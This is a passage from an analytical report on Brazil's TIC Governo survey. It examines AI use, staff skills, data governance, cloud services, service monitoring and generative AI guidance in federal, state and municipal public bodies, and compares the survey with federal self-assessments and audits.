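| Ethical questions | 4% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 18% |

The apparent federal advantage disappears. Federal non-users were, if anything, more likely than the others to lack trained people, although there are only about 45 of them and a handful of different answers would close the gap. They also worried more about privacy. Few of them said that they had no need for AI, whereas nearly half of municipal non-users did. Training alone may therefore do less in the municipalities than the published ranking suggests. (Some of these non-users may also have AI already, since at least one in fourteen went on to report an internal generative initiative.)

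Among bodies that did not use AI, the share that lacked trained people appears to have barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 editions. It went from about 68% to 66% for federal bodies and from 52% to 51% for state bodies, if the published 2023 figures are shares of all bodies, as the 2025 ones are. On that reading, the published federal figure fell from 34% to 19% mainly because many bodies started using AI between the two editions.

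These figures do not show how many bodies with AI are short of skilled staff, because interviewers did not ask those bodies. The federal government's form put the question to bodies with AI as well. Santos and colleagues report that, of the 234 federal bodies it covered, 187 lacked money to develop, buy or implement AI, 170 had trouble hiring or keeping skilled people, and 165 had inadequate digital infrastructure. At most 176 of the 234 had no AI solution in operation, so at least 11 of those short of money already had one. Lack of money may be the most common problem here because the form asks about developing AI applications, which usually costs far more than giving staff access to a chatbot.

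## Data practices, digital services and rules for AI

Nearly all federal bodies have an IT department, an IT plan and a committee to oversee it, but only half have a plan for governing their data. About half of municipal governments have no IT department. At all three levels of government, more bodies have internal generative AI initiatives than have given their staff guidance on these tools.

### IT departments

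The chance that a municipal government has an IT department depends heavily on its size. These shares of all municipal governments come from Cetic.br's presentation of the results.

| Inhabitants | IT department, 2023 | IT department, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 28% | 33% |
| More than 10,000 and up to 100,000 | 55% | 58% |
| More than 100,000 and up to 500,000 | 93% | 90% |
| More than 500,000 | 97% | 96% |

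The slight falls in the two largest groups could easily be due to which governments answered. Roughly 1,640 towns in the smallest group had no department, based on the 2025 figure.

Many of those towns still have someone who looks after the computers, usually a contractor. Among all municipal governments without an IT department, 30% have political appointees working in IT and 19% have permanent civil servants. In the smallest towns without a department, 14% have a permanent IT employee. Appointees may leave with the mayor, and contractors may leave when their contracts end, so a town could buy an AI system and have nobody who knows how it works a few years later.

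### Plans and committees for data

Data governance means formal rules and responsibilities for how a body collects, stores, shares and uses data. In 2025, 49% of federal bodies and 41% of state bodies had a plan or policy for it. This gap may not reflect a real federal lead, because interviewers asked only bodies with an IT department, and 15% of state bodies have none. The last column below excludes bodies without an IT department.

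| Formally established | Federal, all | State, all | State, with an IT department (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic IT plan | 97% | 50% | 59% |
| Information security plan | 89% | 54% | 64% |
| Digital transformation plan | 79% | 51% | 60% |
| Data governance plan or policy | 49% | 41% | 48% |
| IT committee | 94% | 33% | 39% |
| Data governance committee | 64% | 38% | 45% |

One row, on IT committees, can be checked against Cetic.br's full table, *B7A*. That table also gives 39% for the states, as a share of bodies with an IT department.

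Among bodies with an IT department, federal and state bodies are about equally likely to have a data governance plan, but federal bodies are far ahead on every other plan in the table. Federal bodies also tend to set up a data committee before writing a data governance plan, since at least 15% have the committee without the plan.

An agency can answer yes to these questions in Cetic.br's federal and state questionnaire even if another public body drew up the plan, for example because a statewide policy covers the agency. The official answering doesn't have to say whether anyone follows the plan.

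Cetic.br asked every municipal government about the same four plans, whether or not it had an IT department, but the presentation of results omits the answers. Cetic.br did not ask municipal governments about committees.

### Personal data

The LGPD questions matter for AI because a chatbot or a prediction model may handle names, addresses, health records or tax debts. At every level of government, interviewers ask whether the body has someone in charge of applying the law, whether it has appointed a data protection officer and whether citizens can contact it online about the use of their data. They ask only federal and state bodies about privacy programmes and plans for responding to incidents such as leaks. Cetic.br's 2025 presentation lists the privacy module but gives no results from it, so the 2021 figures for data protection officers are the latest in this report.

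Cetic.br has published one 2025 municipal result, on training. According to Cetic.br's *G2*, 35% of municipal governments with an IT department had given at least one member of the IT staff a course on the LGPD. That is about 17% of all municipal governments. Among those with a department, the share that had given a course rises from 30% in towns of up to 10,000 inhabitants to 82% in cities of more than 500,000.

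### Cloud services

Interviewers asked about cloud services only in municipal governments with an IT department, so the last column shows Cetic.br's published municipal figures divided by 0.49, the share of municipal governments that have such a department.

| Cloud service | Federal | State | Municipal, published | Municipal, with an IT department (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 88% | 61% | 33% | 67% |
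| Storage of files or databases | 66% | 47% | 26% | 53% |
| Office software | 83% | 35% | 23% | 47% |
| Processing capacity | 44% | 31% | 17% | 35% |

The 33% for e-mail is therefore a minimum. If every town without an IT department also paid for cloud e-mail, the national figure would be 84%. Neither extreme is likely, but small towns with nobody to run a mail server have good reason to pay for cloud e-mail.

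It is fair to wonder whether the chart simply has the wrong label and the 33% is already a share of governments with a department. The state capitals suggest that it is not. There are 26 of them in the survey, and 25 have an IT department. The published cloud figures for capitals are 50%, 46%, 46% and 42%, which match 13, 12, 12 and 11 out of 26. Out of 25, each capital would count for four points, and none of those percentages could occur. (This assumes that all the capitals answered, which their other results also fit.)

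The correction reverses the comparison between capitals and other municipalities on cloud e-mail. On the published base, 50% of capitals use it, compared with 33% of other municipalities. Among governments with an IT department, the share is lower in capitals, at 52% compared with about 67%, perhaps because capitals are more likely to run their own servers.

Processing capacity is the cloud service most closely tied to AI, because a public body needs a lot of it to train or run its own models. A town that uses ChatGPT does not need much, because the supplier does the computing. Low figures in the last row are therefore much more of a constraint on building AI than on buying it.

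### Monitoring digital services

Interviewers asked bodies with a website whether, in the last 12 months, they had collected data on the use of their digital services and whether they had measured users' satisfaction.

| Bodies with a website | Collected usage data | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 63% | 56% |
| State | 47% | 33% |
| Municipal | 30% | 22% |
| Municipal, up to 10,000 inhabitants | 25% | 18% |
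| Municipal, more than 500,000 inhabitants | 85% | 49% |

Many more municipal governments offer online services than monitor them. Among those with a website, 83% issue electronic invoices and 69% issue documents such as licences online. Manuella Maia Ribeiro, who coordinates the surveys, argues in Cetic.br's press release that governments cannot tell whether a service meets people's needs if they do not monitor it.

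The same goes for an AI service. Suppose a town puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about property tax. The town could use usage data to count how many people opened it and how many gave up halfway, and a satisfaction survey to learn whether users found the answers helpful. An employee would still have to check a sample of answers to see whether the chatbot gave the right deadline. But without usage data or survey results, the town would have no way to compare the chatbot with the phone line or web page it replaced.

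The monitoring questions cover digital services in general, so a city that monitors its invoice system but not its AI chatbot can truthfully answer yes. Among cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, 55% have generative AI initiatives for the public and 49% measure satisfaction with any digital service. At least about three of these cities therefore have such an initiative but do not measure satisfaction with any digital service.

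### Guidance on generative AI

A guide, manual or set of instructions for staff on generative AI exists in 43% of federal bodies, 30% of state bodies and 10% of municipal governments. Interviewers asked all respondents this question, so each percentage is based on the full sample. Subtracting each percentage from the corresponding share with an internal generative AI initiative gives the minimum share with an initiative but no guidance.

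| Level | Internal initiative | Guidance | Initiative without guidance, minimum | The same, as a share of bodies with an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 65% | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| State | 56% | 30% | 26% | 46% |
| Municipal | 31% | 10% | 21% | 68% |

These figures are minimums because some bodies may have guidance without an initiative, such as a department that circulates a memo forbidding ChatGPT. Out of every 100 federal bodies, 65 have an initiative and 43 have guidance. If all 43 are among the 65, then 22 have an initiative but no guidance. If 10 of the 43 have no initiative, that number rises to 32. The published tables don't allow an exact figure, but the true share with an initiative and no guidance could be as high as 57% of federal bodies, 56% of state bodies and 31% of municipal governments.

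The last column shows that at least a third of the federal bodies with an initiative lack guidance, as do at least two-thirds of the municipal governments with one. The three gaps are similar in percentage points, so they don't show this difference.

Even among cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, 57% have an internal initiative but 26% have guidance, a gap of 31 points. In towns of up to 10,000, the gap is 20 points, mostly because fewer of them have an initiative. The gap is smallest in the Public Prosecutor's Office, where 88% of bodies have initiatives and 84% have guidance.

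### Courses and purchased tools

More federal and state bodies train their staff to use generative AI than write rules for it. Courses exist in 59% of federal bodies, 44% of state bodies and 14% of municipal governments. In cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, the share is 53%, about twice the share that have guidance on using it.

Fewer bodies have bought a generative AI tool for their staff (46% of federal bodies, 27% of state bodies and 10% of municipal governments). By the same subtraction as before, at least 19%, 29% and 21% respectively have an internal initiative without a purchased tool. Their employees might use free accounts, software built in-house or a tool shared by another public body. The survey does not distinguish between these situations, although they are very different for data protection. For example, an employee who pastes a citizen's file into a free chatbot sends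 personal data to a company with which the government has no contract.

In the Public Prosecutor's Office, 96% of bodies have bought a generative AI tool, but only 88% report an initiative to use one internally. About two bodies must therefore have paid for generative AI for their staff but told the interviewer they had no such initiative. Officials may reserve the word "initiative" for something more organised than handing out licences. If so, the figures somewhat understate both internal use and the gaps between use and guidance.

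### AI training for IT staff

The share of federal and state bodies where IT staff have taken an AI course rose from 30% in Cetic.br's *H3C* for 2023 to 62% in the *H3C* for 2025. It rose from 60% to 84% in federal bodies and from 26% to 59% in state bodies.

Both figures are shares of all bodies, but interviewers asked only those with an IT department. The share not asked grew from 9% to 14%, so the published figures slightly understate the rise. Among the bodies asked, the share rose from about 33% to 72%. In 2025 Cetic.br stopped limiting the question on AI use to bodies with an IT department, but kept that limit for this question.

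Among municipal governments with an IT department, 28% have sent someone on an AI course, according to Cetic.br's *H3C*. The comparable figures are therefore 28% and 72%, or about 14% and 62% of all bodies. In towns of up to 10,000 inhabitants, a third have an IT department and a fifth of those have sent someone on an AI course, or about 7% of the towns. Four times as many of these towns have an internal generative AI initiative.

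One employee who took one short course is enough for a yes answer. The doubling is good evidence that interest in AI has spread through IT departments, but not that they can now test a model or negotiate a contract for one.

### Comparison with federal records and audits

The federal government's annual self-assessment and TIC Governo show similar results on committees. In the 2025 self-assessment results on gov.br, 218 of 234 bodies (93%) agreed at least partly that a digital governance committee decides on their use of technology. Cetic.br found an IT committee in 94% of federal bodies.

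In the self-assessment, 112 of the 202 bodies with a current IT master plan said that their committee had monitored whether the body carried out the plan's actions and purchases. That is 55% of those asked, or 48% of all 234 bodies. Having a committee is therefore a poor guide to whether a body would notice an AI project going wrong. In addition, 142 bodies disagreed that their IT budget was adequate.

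The two sources differ much more on data governance. *Data Governance in the Federal Public Administration* (Farias and Souza, 2026) reports that more than 68% of the 234 bodies placed themselves on the two lowest of five levels for data governance structures, where these are absent or informal. Fewer than 10% chose the top two. Yet 64% of federal bodies told Cetic.br they had a formally established data governance committee. The two sources cover different groups of bodies, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some officials may have counted a general digital committee that also deals with data.

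In ruling 457/2026, which Farias and Souza analyse, the Federal Court of Accounts assessed five federal executive organisations and found low maturity in most of them, with poorly integrated databases and a dependence on old systems. The court chose the five using results from the 2023 self-assessment, so they are not a random sample. It also criticised the lack of a data governance unit separate from IT. TIC Governo could miss data governance run outside IT, such as from a state agency's planning office, because its interviewers put the data governance questions to the IT official and skip bodies without an IT department.

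Farias and Souza argue that public bodies need a data governance policy before they can use AI in a structured way. They note that 79% of the bodies are at the second or third level in basing decisions on data, while 85% are at the lowest two levels in AI strategy. These figures show that AI strategy lags behind, but they can't show that a missing data policy is the cause, because a lack of money or skilled staff would produce the same pattern.

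The self-assessment has its own weaknesses. According to the form on gov.br, the government shares the answers with the comptroller general and the Federal Court of Accounts, and uses them to allocate pay supplements and IT analysts. Public bodies therefore have reasons to slant their answers that they would not have in a confidential survey. The Secretaria de Governo Digital, which manages the form, also pre-filled the previous year's answers to questions whose meaning had not changed, so outdated answers can remain if nobody corrects them.

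Federal rules on data were unfinished in mid-2026. gov.br's *Políticas Internas de Governança de Dados*, a guide for the federal executive, contains a model policy that bodies can adapt. Farias and Souza noted in June 2026 that the government still had to write the guide's other two parts, on strategy and implementation, and that the decree to create a federal data governance policy was still a draft.

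There is less evidence on AI ethics. *Operationalizing AI Ethics in the Public Sector* (2025), a survey of 87 federal, state and municipal civil servants, found dedicated AI ethics roles or committees in 18.6% of organisations, and more than half reported never having held training. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but the survey covers a subject that TIC Governo does not.

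### What the survey does not ask

TIC Governo has no question on how many AI systems a public body runs or whether it keeps a list of them, so a ministry with one chatbot and a ministry with forty models both count as using AI. The federal self-assessment does count systems.

Interviewers also do not ask whether a body assesses the possible harm of a system before using it, or whether an employee reviews its output before a decision takes effect. If a state agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as suspicious, its official can report the type of AI and its purpose, fraud detection. The interview would not cover whether the agency stops payments automatically, how often the model is wrong or how a claimant can appeal.

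The survey's question on guidance covers only generative tools. In 2025, 22% of state bodies used AI to recognise images, which can include faces, but the survey has no question on rules for that use. It also has no questions on what bodies spend on AI or what they gain from it. Officials report using AI to improve services, but not whether waiting times or errors fell.

Some of this would be hard to collect in a 45-minute telephone call, because an IT manager may not know the error rate of a model that another department bought. Information on human review would be easier to collect. Interviewers already ask every body that uses AI which types it uses and for what purposes, and they could also ask whether an employee checks the results before the body acts on them.
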